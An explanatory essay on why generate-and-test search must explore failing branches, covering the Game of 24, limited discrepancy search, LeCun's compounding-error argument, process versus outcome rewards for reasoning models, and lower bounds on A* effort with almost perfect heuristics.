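# Why generate-and-test search needs candidates that will fail

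## What is generate-and-test search, and what counts as a failed candidate?

Generate-and-test search solves problems by having one process propose possible solutions and another check them, until a proposal passes. It is one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence, and chess programs, theorem provers and route planners all use some form of it. Language models that work through a problem in writing often do much the same when they try an approach, find that it fails, and try another. The people who train these models can reward or penalise the failed attempts. Whether penalising them makes sense depends on how far any search can succeed without failing along the way.

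A candidate is a possible solution, or part of one, that a search proposes before anyone knows whether it works. In generate-and-test search, a generator proposes candidates and a tester accepts or rejects them. Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* gives the example of a combination safe, where the person turning the dial is the generator and the safe is the tester. If the safe is well designed, the only way in is to try combinations until one opens it.

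### Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13

Most problems give a searcher more information than a safe does, because their solutions are built in steps and a partial solution can already look good or bad. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once, to reach 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the instance 4, 9, 10 and 13 to illustrate search with a language model.

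A state is a situation that the search can be in, which in this game is the set of numbers still to be combined. A move turns one state into another by replacing two numbers with their sum, their product, one of their two differences or one of their two quotients. The four starting numbers form six pairs, and each pair has six possible results, so there are 36 possible first moves. There are then 18 possible moves with the three remaining numbers, and 6 with the last two. The states and moves form a search tree with the starting state at its root. Each path from root to tip is one complete attempt. A branch is a line of steps that the search follows from a choice point.

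This tree has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 paths (division by zero rules out a few). Published figures differ because they measure different things. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) gives 1,536, which is 4! orderings of the numbers times 4³ choices of operator, ignoring where the brackets go. Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) count nearly 13,000 distinct expressions in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, using what they call a cursory calculation.

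Only nine of the 3,888 paths, or one in 432, end at 24. All nine are variants of two solutions, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). After 29 of the 36 first moves, 24 can no longer be reached.

Suppose a search begins with 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13. None of the 108 ways of continuing from there gives 24, although 10 + 13 = 23 is close. The search has to backtrack, or return to an earlier choice point and try another branch. It might next try 10 − 9 = 1, leaving 1, 4 and 13. Multiplying the 4 by 6 would give 24, but 1 and 13 do not make 6, and no other combination works. After backtracking again, the search tries 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10, then 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. The tester accepts, and the search returns (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

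A player with some experience would not pick first moves at random. One sensible rule is to leave the 4 alone and look for a 6. Such a rule is a heuristic, an estimate of how promising a state is, which the search uses to choose what to explore next. The rule helps, since 5 of the 18 first moves that leave the 4 alone can still lead to 24, compared with only 2 of the 18 that use it up. But the other 13 moves that follow the rule still fail, including 10 − 9 = 1. A perfect heuristic would give the true chance of success at every state (or the true number of steps left, where the aim is a short solution), and a player who had one would never make any of the 29 useless first moves.

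### Newell and Simon on searching less

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first problem-solving programs, turned this picture into a general account of problem solving. Newell had learned about heuristics, "the art of guided search", in George Polya's classes at Stanford, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024).

The Logic Theorist, an early program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, looked for proofs in symbolic logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It did so by limiting which candidates it tried. When it tried to derive a theorem by substituting into one it already had, it first picked out those of similar form, and so attempted the substitution in only about a tenth of the theorems available. The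 best exhaustive method its designers could devise would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes.

The program still ran into many of what they called blind alleys. It spent about 45 minutes on one theorem when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, but only about 15 minutes when it had just the axioms and one earlier theorem, because it considered a different set of possibilities.

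Newell and Simon stated the general idea in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They wrote that to state a problem is to designate a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions, and that to solve it is to generate something that passes the test. They then asked why one can't generate a passing candidate straight away, and answered that knowing how to test a thing does not mean knowing how to construct it. In chess, for example, anyone can recognise checkmate, but while there are generators of moves, there are no generators of winning moves.

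A problem solver can arrange for good candidates to come early. This matters because the search tree grows exponentially with depth. If every state offers *B* moves and solutions lie *D* moves deep, the tree has *B*<sup>*D*</sup> paths. Chess programs of the time sometimes grew trees of a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed the difference to a more selective generator. At each position, the grandmaster considers only the few moves likely to matter. They therefore claimed that search is fundamental to intelligence in problem solving, but that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence, which lies in reducing what the system has to generate.

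Sometimes a generator can be designed to produce only the solution. Newell and Simon give the equation *AX* + *B* = *CX* + *D*. A bad generator proposes numbers for *X* and substitutes them in, while a good one subtracts *CX* from both sides, then *B*, then divides by *A* − *C*. Each of these steps preserves the solution and brings the equation closer to the form "*X* = something", so the search never branches or backtracks. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, has the same property. The computation may be long, but every step leads towards the solution.

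Bennett and Dietterich describe the general technique as moving information from the tester into the generator. In some cases a designer can move so much that no test remains, and everything the generator produces is a solution. Moving information this way makes the generator less flexible. A generator that proposes any integer can be used for many equations by changing the test, but one with a single equation's answer built in works only for that equation.

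Newell and Simon treat such cases as exceptions. Greater selectivity usually slows the branching without stopping it, so the explosion is "only postponed". If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no generator could beat blind trial except by luck. The interesting problems fall between these extremes, with enough structure to guide a search but not enough to make it unnecessary.

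### Three ways for a branch to fail

A failed branch is any branch that the search explores and then abandons. The term covers three different things, and an argument for one may not apply to the others.

The clearest kind of failed candidate is the dead end, a branch from which no solution can be reached. 4 + 9 = 13 begins a dead end, although the sum is correct. So does 10 − 9 = 1, which was also reasonable to propose because it followed a rule that improves the odds. Only looking further showed that the rule had failed in this case. Whether a move is reasonable depends on what the searcher knew when proposing it, so a reasonable move can still lead to a dead end.

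A surplus branch could reach a solution but adds nothing to the one the search returns. Suppose the search had computed 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13 and 19, then dropped that branch and found (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) instead. The abandoned branch contained no mistakes and was two moves from success, since 19 − 13 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. The effort spent on it was unnecessary, but a searcher that could not yet tell which branch would work had no way of knowing that.

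A faulty step is one that is itself wrong, such as an arithmetic slip or an invalid inference. If the search reaches 4, 4 and 10 and writes 10 − 4 = 5, it will abandon a branch that could have succeeded, because 4 and 5 do not make 24. An uncaught error can also end up in the final answer. Sel and colleagues show a model's attempt at 11, 10, 5 and 1 that ends with ((11 − 10) × 1) × 5 − 1 = 24. The expression equals 4, and it uses the 1 twice.

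Better arithmetic eliminates faulty steps but doesn't change the tree, where 29 of the 36 first moves are still useless. Avoiding dead ends requires information about what lies further down the tree.

### Searches written out as text

A language model produces text from left to right, and the text it writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A single trace can record an entire search, including backtracking. Sel and colleagues wrote examples of such traces and put them in a model's prompt for it to imitate. In one, the goal is to make 24 from 8, 6, 4 and 4. The example starts with 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 4, 4 and 2. It then lists what 4 + 4, 4 − 4, 4 × 4 and 4 ÷ 4 could each lead to, and none reaches 24. After these four failures, the next line has 4 + 2 = 6, and 6 × 4 makes 24.

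Recording failed attempts is older than language models. Newell and colleagues had the Logic Theorist print its successful and unsuccessful attempts, much as one asks a person to think aloud. On the theorem "*p* implies *p*", the printout would show the program failing to find a usable substitution, then trying the subproblem "prove *p*", which it cannot solve because an arbitrary statement *p* need not be true. Later a different method succeeds. They cautioned that how much trial and error an observer sees depends on how much the computer prints, and that people may go through trial and error with no outward sign. They could check exactly how their own program's printout corresponded to its processing. A language model generates its own trace, so we can't assume that the trace corresponds to the model's processing.

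Developers train models to reason partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring text more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for a problem *x* and an answer *y*,

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\},$$

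which is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. A process reward scores each step in the light of the problem and the steps before it, and adds up the scores. For a trace of *T* steps the total is *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*T*</sub>, where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the score of step *t*.

An outcome reward is hard to cheat when the checker is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, but it doesn't directly show which steps helped. It also gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning, a problem *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) discusses. Process rewards can locate the error in such a solution, but they usually come from a second trained model, which may be biased or open to exploitation.

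When a trace contains a search, the process reward *r*<sub>*t*</sub> may penalise the search itself, depending on what it measures. Suppose a trace tries 4 + 9, backs out and finds the solution, so its outcome reward is 1. If the process reward measures whether each step is correct, 4 + 9 = 13 passes. If it measures whether a solution is still reachable after the step, the same line scores zero. The surplus line 9 + 10 = 19 passes under both definitions, and the slip 10 − 4 = 5 fails under both. An instruction to penalise flawed steps could mean either definition, but only the second penalises the model for having searched.

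### The thesis

Unless it has a perfect heuristic, a generate-and-test search cannot guarantee that it will solve every solvable problem in a class without ever exploring a branch that fails.

Here, "perfect heuristic" includes any procedure that picks a right move at every state it reaches. The algebra procedure qualifies, even though it has no score for every conceivable state. The thesis concerns guarantees over a class of problems. On any single puzzle, a search may play 13 − 9 first by luck, and a search that never guesses can avoid failed branches by leaving problems unsolved. The thesis also doesn't justify faulty steps, since a search can do all its arithmetic correctly and still reach a dead end by choosing 4 + 9.

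On this reading, the thesis is nearly true by definition, because the choices of a search that always chose correctly would contain the information that is missing under the condition. The substantive questions are how often real problems meet the condition and how much failure remains when a heuristic is good but imperfect.

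## Why does a good heuristic still lead into dead ends?

If a heuristic picks a good branch 95% of the time, a search that follows it without backtracking will solve a problem that takes 30 choices only about one time in five, because every choice must be good.

A choice is good here if a solution still lies somewhere below it in the tree. Suppose a solution takes *d* choices, and that the heuristic makes a good choice with probability *p* each time, given that all the earlier choices were good. One uninterrupted path then succeeds with probability

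$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{d \text{ times}} = p^d.$$

The chance of success is about 0.21 with *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 30, and about 0.37 with *p* = 0.99 and *d* = 100. A 90% chance over 100 choices requires *p* ≈ 0.9989, or roughly one error in 950 choices. When *p* is close to 1, the chance of success depends almost entirely on *d*(1 − *p*), the expected number of errors along the path. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a path about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

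### Bad nodes, mistakes and wrong turns

The formula is part of a model in Harvey and Ginsberg's *Limited Discrepancy Search* (1995). The model describes a tree in which every node, or state, has two children. A node is bad if it lies in a dead end, and good otherwise. A mistake is a bad node with a good parent, so it is the point where a path enters a dead end. The heuristic ranks the two children, and it makes a wrong turn when it ranks a bad child ahead of a good one.

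Two probabilities in the model are easy to confuse. The mistake probability *m* is the chance that a randomly chosen child of a good node is bad, which depends on the problem alone. The heuristic probability *p* is the chance that the child ranked first is good, which depends on the heuristic as well. Ranking at random gives *p* = 1 − *m*. Walsh, in *Depth-bounded Discrepancy Search* (1997), lists what can happen at a good node:

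- Both children are good, with probability 1 − 2*m*.
- One child is bad and the heuristic ranks it second, with probability *p* + 2*m* − 1.
- One child is bad and the heuristic ranks it first, with probability 1 − *p*.

If *m* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.975, these come to 80%, 17.5% and 2.5%. Four choices in five can't go wrong, whichever option the heuristic picks. Where the choice matters, the heuristic is right 87.5% of the time, which is good but well below *p*.

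### Depth-first search below an early mistake

When a path fails, plain depth-first search backtracks to the most recent choice and tries the other child. It reconsiders an earlier choice only after everything below it has failed. If the first choice in a 30-level binary tree is a mistake, the search must rule out about 537 million paths before it changes that choice.

Harvey and Ginsberg calculated depth-first search's chance of finding a solution when *m* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.95. The chance was 0.21 after the first path and barely higher after about 30 times as much work.

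Walsh's experiments show that wrong guesses delay some searches far more than others. He ran depth-first search on 10,000 solvable logic problems, in which 200 variables must be set to true or false to satisfy a list of constraints. The search solved at least half of the problems on the first branch and 99% within 19 branches. But the 99.9th percentile was 761,095 branches, and two problems remained unsolved after more than 200 million. In a set of scheduling problems Walsh cites, one bad initial guess could commit a search to a subtree of around 2<sup>70</sup> nodes.

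### Limited discrepancy search, step by step

Harvey and Ginsberg's remedy, limited discrepancy search, is based on the intuition that when a good heuristic fails, it has probably made only one or two wrong choices. They define a discrepancy as a choice that goes against the heuristic, and the search tries paths with few discrepancies before paths with many.

Take a tree with three levels of choices, and write L for following the heuristic and R for going against it.

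1. With no discrepancies allowed, the search follows the heuristic all the way: LLL.
2. If that fails, it allows one discrepancy, which adds RLL, LRL and LLR.
3. It then allows two, which adds RRL, RLR and LRR.
4. Finally it allows three, which adds RRR and completes the tree.

The search therefore finds a solution if there is one. The original version repeats earlier paths in each round, and generates 20 paths to cover these eight. Korf's *Improved Limited Discrepancy Search* (1996) removed the repetition by generating only the paths with exactly the permitted number of discrepancies. On a complete search of a 30-level tree, the original generates 16 times as many path ends as Korf's version. The saving is small when a search stops after the first few rounds, which is when Harvey and Ginsberg expected the method to be useful.

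The early rounds take little computation because few paths differ from the heuristic's path in only one or two places. A tree of height 100 has about 10<sup>30</sup> paths, of which 100 contain one discrepancy and 4,950 contain two.

Harvey and Ginsberg worked through this case with *m* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.975. They measured effort in probes, each a single path followed until it succeeds or reaches a dead end. Random probing needs 26,096 probes for a 50% chance of success. By their figures, limited discrepancy search has a similar chance after about twenty. Following the heuristic once succeeds about 8% of the time.

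Some of the gain comes from undoing wrong turns, and some comes from trying again elsewhere in the tree. A probe that goes against the heuristic at the root enters the other half of the tree, which in this model contains a solution 82.5% of the time. If it does, following the heuristic the rest of the way down has about an 8% chance of reaching a solution. Even so, a run that succeeds on its twentieth probe has followed nineteen paths that failed. For a single path to have a 50% chance of success, *p* would have to rise from 0.975 to about 0.993, which means eliminating nearly three-quarters of the wrong turns.

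The results on real scheduling problems were less dramatic. On thirteen benchmark problems, limited discrepancy search clearly beat plain backtracking and random probing, with schedules that averaged 4.9% longer than the best known. But depth-first search with random restarts did equally well, and a method that allowed only short backtracks did slightly better, at 4.2%. Combining short backtracks with limited discrepancies gave the best result, 3.68%.

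### Are early choices less reliable than late ones?

Harvey and Ginsberg kept *p* constant to simplify the mathematics, but they believed that heuristics are usually less accurate near the root, where the search has made few decisions. Walsh designed depth-bounded discrepancy search around that belief. The first pass follows the heuristic throughout. The second goes against the heuristic only at the root. The third tries both children of the root and goes against the heuristic at the next level, and each later pass extends this pattern one level deeper. Below its depth limit, each pass always follows the heuristic.

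On the 200-variable logic problems, this brought the 99.9th percentile down from 761,095 branches to 859. It did slightly worse on ordinary instances, where its 99th percentile was 87 branches and depth-first search's was 19. On the largest problems in another family with many solutions, depth-first search averaged about 21,800 branches, Korf's version of limited discrepancy search averaged 239, and Walsh's method averaged 198. When Walsh tightened the constraints until the problems were barely solvable, depth-first search did best.

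Korf had already found an opposite case, in which depth-first search beat limited discrepancy search. The task was to divide a set of integers into two groups with sums as nearly equal as possible, using a weak heuristic that always adds the next number to the smaller group. Depth-first search did better even when perfect divisions were plentiful. Korf tentatively suggested that the early choices probably mattered little, while persistence near the bottom of the tree mattered a lot. He criticized both methods, calling limited discrepancy search a "dilettante" and faulting depth-first search for "excessive diligence".

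In *The Accuracy of Search Heuristics* (2008), Leventhal and Sellmann directly measured how often heuristics choose correctly on knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They counted only the choices where one side led to a better solution than the other. A rounding heuristic started close to chance at the root, was right about 87% of the time by depth 10, and levelled off at about 89% from around depth 15. Harvey and Ginsberg had assumed constant accuracy, and Walsh's method implicitly requires nearly perfect accuracy further down, so the result fits neither. Some poor heuristics became less accurate with depth. Leventhal and Sellmann attribute these changes to the heuristic's early choices, which determine the subproblems that remain. Those subproblems may suit the heuristic better or worse than the original problem did.

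Korf's rewriting also reversed the order of search within each round, so that it tried late discrepancies first. Prosser and Unsworth (2011) noticed this and compared the two orders in *Limited Discrepancy Search Revisited*. On number partitioning, the two performed about the same. On one group of scheduling problems, the order mattered only when the heuristic was informative but unreliable. On one such instance, trying early discrepancies first took 4,190 nodes and trying late ones first took 64,855. Trying early discrepancies first was also consistently better on a set of random graph problems. Early choices do seem to be less reliable for many useful heuristics, but this doesn't always hold.

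### How far the formula depends on its assumptions

If *p* varies along the path, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. For a given average, that product is largest when the probabilities are all equal, so a path is slightly less likely to succeed when they vary. Walsh also tried a heuristic whose *p* rose steadily from 0.9 at the root to 1 at depth 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives a success rate of about 0.5% for one path, close to the 0.6% from a constant 0.95. Knowing where errors are likely helps in deciding where to backtrack, but it hardly changes how often the first path fails.

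The calculation defines *p* for a choice whose predecessors were all good, so it doesn't need the choices to be independent. Dependence matters when someone averages *p* over many problems. Suppose a heuristic never errs on half of the problems and has *p* = 0.9 on the rest. Its average accuracy is 95%, but paths of 30 choices succeed 52% of the time, compared with the 21% expected from 0.95<sup>30</sup>. All the errors fall in the hard half, where the first path still fails 96% of the time.

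The remaining assumption behind the *p*<sup>*d*</sup> formula is that the search never backtracks, so it can't recover from errors. Limited discrepancy search does better because it backtracks. Much of the argument over whether the formula applies to language models concerns this assumption.

### LeCun's compounding-error argument

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models are "doomed" because they are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text so far. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the calculation from his slides. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then

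$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

for an answer of *n* tokens. This is *p*<sup>*d*</sup> with every token counted as a choice. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that at *e* = 1% the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1% about every 700. LeCun's posts, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, add that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

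Language models nevertheless write coherent texts of many pages. One reason is that most departures from a particular text do no harm. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes the argument that we want a continuation that makes sense, not one that matches a particular sequence. In Harvey and Ginsberg's terms, most nodes have more than one good child.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, turn a similar idea into a formula with two error rates. They cite evidence that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and they give these *k* key tokens a higher error rate than the rest:

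$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If *k* grows more slowly than *n*, accuracy falls much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues describe this as a synthesis of other people's findings and acknowledge that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark. The first factor is still *p*<sup>*d*</sup>, but *d* is now the number of consequential choices.

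Errors are also not independent of each other, and this dependence does not always help the model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports experiments that inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

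LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which Lex Fridman responded by asking whether the process could correct itself. If it can, the formula no longer gives the chance of a correct answer. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning to the track at each step. He reports no data for it, but its consequences are easy to calculate. If a text goes off track with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, the chance that it is on track after *n* steps is

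$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, this levels off at about 91% as the text gets longer. LeCun's formula gives 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

A model can't always recover from a dead end by trying again. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that compounding errors are failures to carry out a plan. A model may also have never learned to plan, in which case its later attempts may be no better than its first.

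### Repair comes after the error

About 91% of the imaginary model's 1,000-step texts end on track, but only 0.004% stay on track throughout. Nearly all of the successful texts therefore contain an error that the model later repaired. The objection to LeCun's argument is a good one if the question is whether the final answer will be right, but repairing errors doesn't make an error-free trace more likely.

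A search can backtrack from a bad branch only after entering it. When the heuristic correctly avoids a bad branch, there is nothing to undo. A better heuristic reduces the number of bad branches the search enters, and backtracking lets the search succeed despite those it still enters.

A searcher can catch a faulty step by rereading the line, but can recognize a dead end, such as the one after 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24, only by exploring the continuations. A process verifier may flag a bad branch earlier, but it needs at least the beginning of the branch to score. Detecting an error also doesn't guarantee that the model will correct it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) cites evidence that a model's internal states can indicate that its earlier text is wrong, and suggests that the model may then simply continue in the same way.

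Some methods leave no errors in the finished text. Ordinary generation can't roll back an early error, for example, so *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes generating text in segments and correcting them. The model still has to write a faulty segment before it can be corrected.

A search can also look ahead before committing to a choice. Harvey and Ginsberg note that adding short backtracks to their search amounts to giving it a better heuristic, one that avoids any choice that fails within a few steps. The search identifies those choices by exploring the short dead ends below them, so looking ahead *l* steps can increase the amount of search by up to a factor of 2<sup>*l*</sup>.

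## How accurate must a heuristic be before search stops wasting effort?

In some simple planning problems, a search must examine millions of states even if its heuristic is never wrong by more than one step, while a perfect heuristic reduces that to a few dozen. The search examines the extra states, which are not dead ends, because it has to prove that no shorter solution exists.

In this section, a heuristic's accuracy is how close its estimates are to the true remaining cost, rather than how often it picks a good branch, which was the measure in the previous section. Most of the results concern an algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star").

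### The states A* cannot skip

A* finds the cheapest path from a starting state to a goal. For each state *n* that it reaches, it computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where *g* is the cost of the path so far and *h* is the heuristic's estimate of the cost that remains. A route planner might use the distance driven so far for *g* and the straight-line distance to the destination for *h*. Their sum estimates the length of a complete route through *n*. A* repeatedly takes the state with the lowest *f* and expands it, which means generating all the states one step away. It stops when the state it takes is a goal.

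A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates *h*\*, the true remaining cost. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a lowest-cost path, because even the optimistic estimates for the remaining alternatives are at least as high as the cost of the path it has found.

A heuristic is consistent if its estimate never falls by more than the cost of the step just taken:

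$$h(n) \le \text{cost}(n, n') + h(n').$$

Straight-line distance is consistent too. When a heuristic is consistent, *f* never decreases along a path, and A* never has to expand the same state twice.

Let *C*\* be the cost of the cheapest solution. A* expands every state it can reach by a path on which *f* stays below *C*\*. Dechter and Pearl proved in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\** (1985) that if the heuristic is consistent, no other algorithm with the same guarantee can skip these states.

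Their proof works by changing the problem. Suppose the shortest route on a map is 100 km, and an algorithm returns it without checking the roads out of a town where *f* is 90 km. Now add a road from that town to the destination that creates a 95 km route. The heuristic is still consistent on the new map. Because the algorithm never checks the town's roads, it still returns the 100 km route, which is no longer the shortest. An algorithm that is always right must therefore check those roads even on the original map, where none of them leads to a shorter route.

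The proof covers algorithms that search only forwards from the starting state and return an optimal solution whenever the heuristic is admissible. Holte and Zilles (2019), in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\**, add conditions that they credit to Eckerle and colleagues. The algorithm must be deterministic and must learn about the problem only by expanding states. An algorithm that could analyse the whole map in some other way might rule the town out.

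Consistency also matters. If the heuristic is admissible but inconsistent, a rival algorithm can sometimes skip a state that A* expands, but Dechter and Pearl showed that it usually then expands another state that A* skips. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019) proves that every deterministic algorithm has some problem, with an admissible heuristic, on which it does exponentially more work than A* would if the heuristic were first made consistent.

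### How the size of the error affects the search

In the 1970s, Ira Pohl and John Gaschnig worked out how the number of states A* examines depends on the heuristic's error. Their results apply to search trees with a single goal:

| Error in the heuristic | Growth in the worst-case search as solutions get longer |
|---|---|
| At most a constant | Linear |
| Proportional to the logarithm of the remaining cost | Polynomial |
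| A constant fraction of the remaining cost | Exponential |

Suppose every move can be undone, and we measure a route by its number of moves. A route that visits a state *j* moves down a side branch must go *j* moves in and *j* moves back, so it is 2*j* moves longer than the best route. A* must examine that state only if the heuristic underestimates the remaining distance by more than 2*j*.

If the heuristic underestimates by 10 everywhere, the search goes at most four steps into any side branch, however long the solution is. If each state on the solution path has one side branch, and that branch divides in two at every step, this adds 15 states for each state on the path.

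If the heuristic underestimates by 10% instead, the error grows with the distance to the goal. At 100 steps away, the search goes five steps into a side branch and examines 31 states there. At 1,000 steps away, it goes 52 steps in, and that one branch contains about 4.5 quadrillion states.

A constant percentage error is common in practice. Helmert and Mattmüller (2008), in *Accuracy of Admissible Heuristic Functions in Selected Planning Domains*, found that two of the better kinds of general-purpose planning heuristic usually give estimates proportional to the true cost. Other kinds can underestimate that cost by arbitrarily large factors.

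Judea Pearl later showed that essentially the same bounds hold for the average case. But Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, consider the assumptions behind all of these results unrealistic for planning. The results assume search trees with a fixed number of branches at each state, only one goal state, and no transpositions (different paths to the same state). All the common planning benchmarks contain transpositions. Helmert and Röger therefore asked what happens to the constant error, the most favourable row of the table, when these assumptions fail.

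### Sixteen balls and an error of one

Helmert and Röger studied heuristics that equal the true remaining cost minus a constant *c*:

$$(h^* - c)(n) = \max(h^*(n) - c,\ 0).$$

They call such heuristics almost perfect. One of their test problems is Gripper, in which a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the robot needs eight loaded trips of five steps each (two pick-ups, a move and two drops) and seven empty trips back of one step each, so the shortest plan has 47 steps.

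For *k* balls, the number of states the robot can reach is

$$S_k = 2\left(2^k + 2k \cdot 2^{k-1} + k(k-1) \cdot 2^{k-2}\right).$$

The factor of 2 stands for the two rooms the robot can be in, and the three terms cover the cases where it carries no balls, one ball or two. For 16 balls, the formula gives 2 × (65,536 + 1,048,576 + 3,932,160) = 10,092,544 states.

Helmert and Röger proved that for an even number of balls (at least four), a heuristic with an error of 1 forces A* to examine three fewer than half of these states. With 16 balls, that is 5,046,269. An error of 2 does not increase the number. With an error of 3, the number is *S*<sub>*k*</sub> − 2*k* − 2, or 10,092,510, which leaves out only 34 reachable states. A* then has no real advantage over breadth-first search, which uses no heuristic.

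The numbers are this large because the robot can take the balls in any order and any pairing. If a ball the robot is holding counts as being in the robot's room, almost every state with an even number of balls in each room lies on some 47-step plan. The heuristic with an error of 1 gives each of these states an *f* of 46, and A* can't rule out a 46-step plan until it has examined them all. States with an odd number of balls in each room lie on 49-step plans, so a heuristic with an error of 3 gives them an *f* of 46 as well.

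Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges towers of blocks, gives a similar result. In one family of tasks, the arm must move the top block of a tower to the bottom and keep the others in order. It has to set aside most of the other blocks, and it can group them into temporary piles in any way without lengthening the plan. With a heuristic error of 1, A* must examine 17,045 states for a tower of 10 blocks and 103,071,652 for a tower of 15, even though the shortest plan for 15 blocks has only 56 steps.

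In a third family, a lift collects one passenger from each floor and takes everyone to the bottom. With *k* passengers and a heuristic with an error of 4, A* can skip only about (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup> of the states, or roughly one in 660 for 16 passengers.

These theorems cover particular families of tasks. Helmert and Röger suggest that the same exponential growth occurs in "many, maybe all" standard planning benchmarks. On tasks from planning competitions, they found it clearly for Gripper and the lift problems, but their results were less conclusive for Blocksworld and a package-delivery domain. Dinh and Dinh (2013), in *Inconsistency and Accuracy of Heuristics with A\* Search*, point out that most studies have found A* to be faster with more accurate heuristics, and they describe Helmert and Röger's result as specific to certain planning domains. In their experiments on knapsack problems,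 more accurate heuristics often led to fewer expansions. So search can be short when the heuristic's error is small, but a bound on the error doesn't guarantee this by itself.

### These states are surplus branches, not dead ends

In Gripper, A* must examine 5,046,269 states when the heuristic has an error of 1. All of these states lie on a shortest plan, so the branches that A* abandons are extra ways to reach the goal. Gripper has no dead ends, because the robot can always carry a ball back.

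A planner that accepts any plan therefore doesn't need to backtrack. It can pick up whichever balls are nearest, carry them across, and return for more. Helmert and Röger report that FF, a planner that doesn't prove its plans are shortest, solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds. Two of the best optimal planners of the time could solve no more than eight of them within reasonable limits of time and memory, and breadth-first search also solved those eight quickly. Helmert and Röger conclude that the main difficulty in optimal planning is proving that no shorter plan exists, rather than finding the shortest plan.

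This limits what the Gripper numbers can show about failed branches in general. Guaranteeing the best possible answer requires searching surplus branches, which finding any answer that passes a test does not. A student solving a mathematics problem is closer to the second case. The obstacle there is dead ends, which the *p*<sup>*d*</sup> calculation in the previous section describes better than A*'s lower bound does.

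A search that only needs a near-optimal solution doesn't have to rule out every slightly better one. Pohl proposed giving the heuristic extra weight near the start of a search and reducing the weight as the search gets deeper. Dechter and Pearl confirm that if the underlying heuristic is admissible, this method returns a solution whose cost is at most 1 + *ε* times the minimum, where *ε* sets the size of the extra weight.

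A better description of the problem can help even more than a better heuristic. The 16 balls in Gripper are interchangeable, so a search only needs to track how many are in each place, which reduces the 10,092,544 states to 128. Helmert and Röger note that a search that exploits this symmetry can solve arbitrarily large Gripper tasks in time that grows as a low power of the number of balls. They recommend work on symmetry and on simplifying problems over further refinement of heuristics.

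### When a search can avoid failed branches

With a perfect heuristic, search becomes trivial. In the lecture slides *Automated Planning*, the whole algorithm is to move repeatedly to the successor state with the shortest true distance to a goal, until reaching one. If all steps have the same length, this follows a shortest path without backtracking.

A* can waste effort even with a perfect heuristic, because every state on a cheapest path then has an *f* of exactly *C*\*, and A* needs a rule for choosing among states with the same *f*. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) proves that, when the heuristic is perfect and every step costs 1, A* makes the fewest possible expansions if it prefers the state with the smallest *h*, and the most possible if it prefers the largest.

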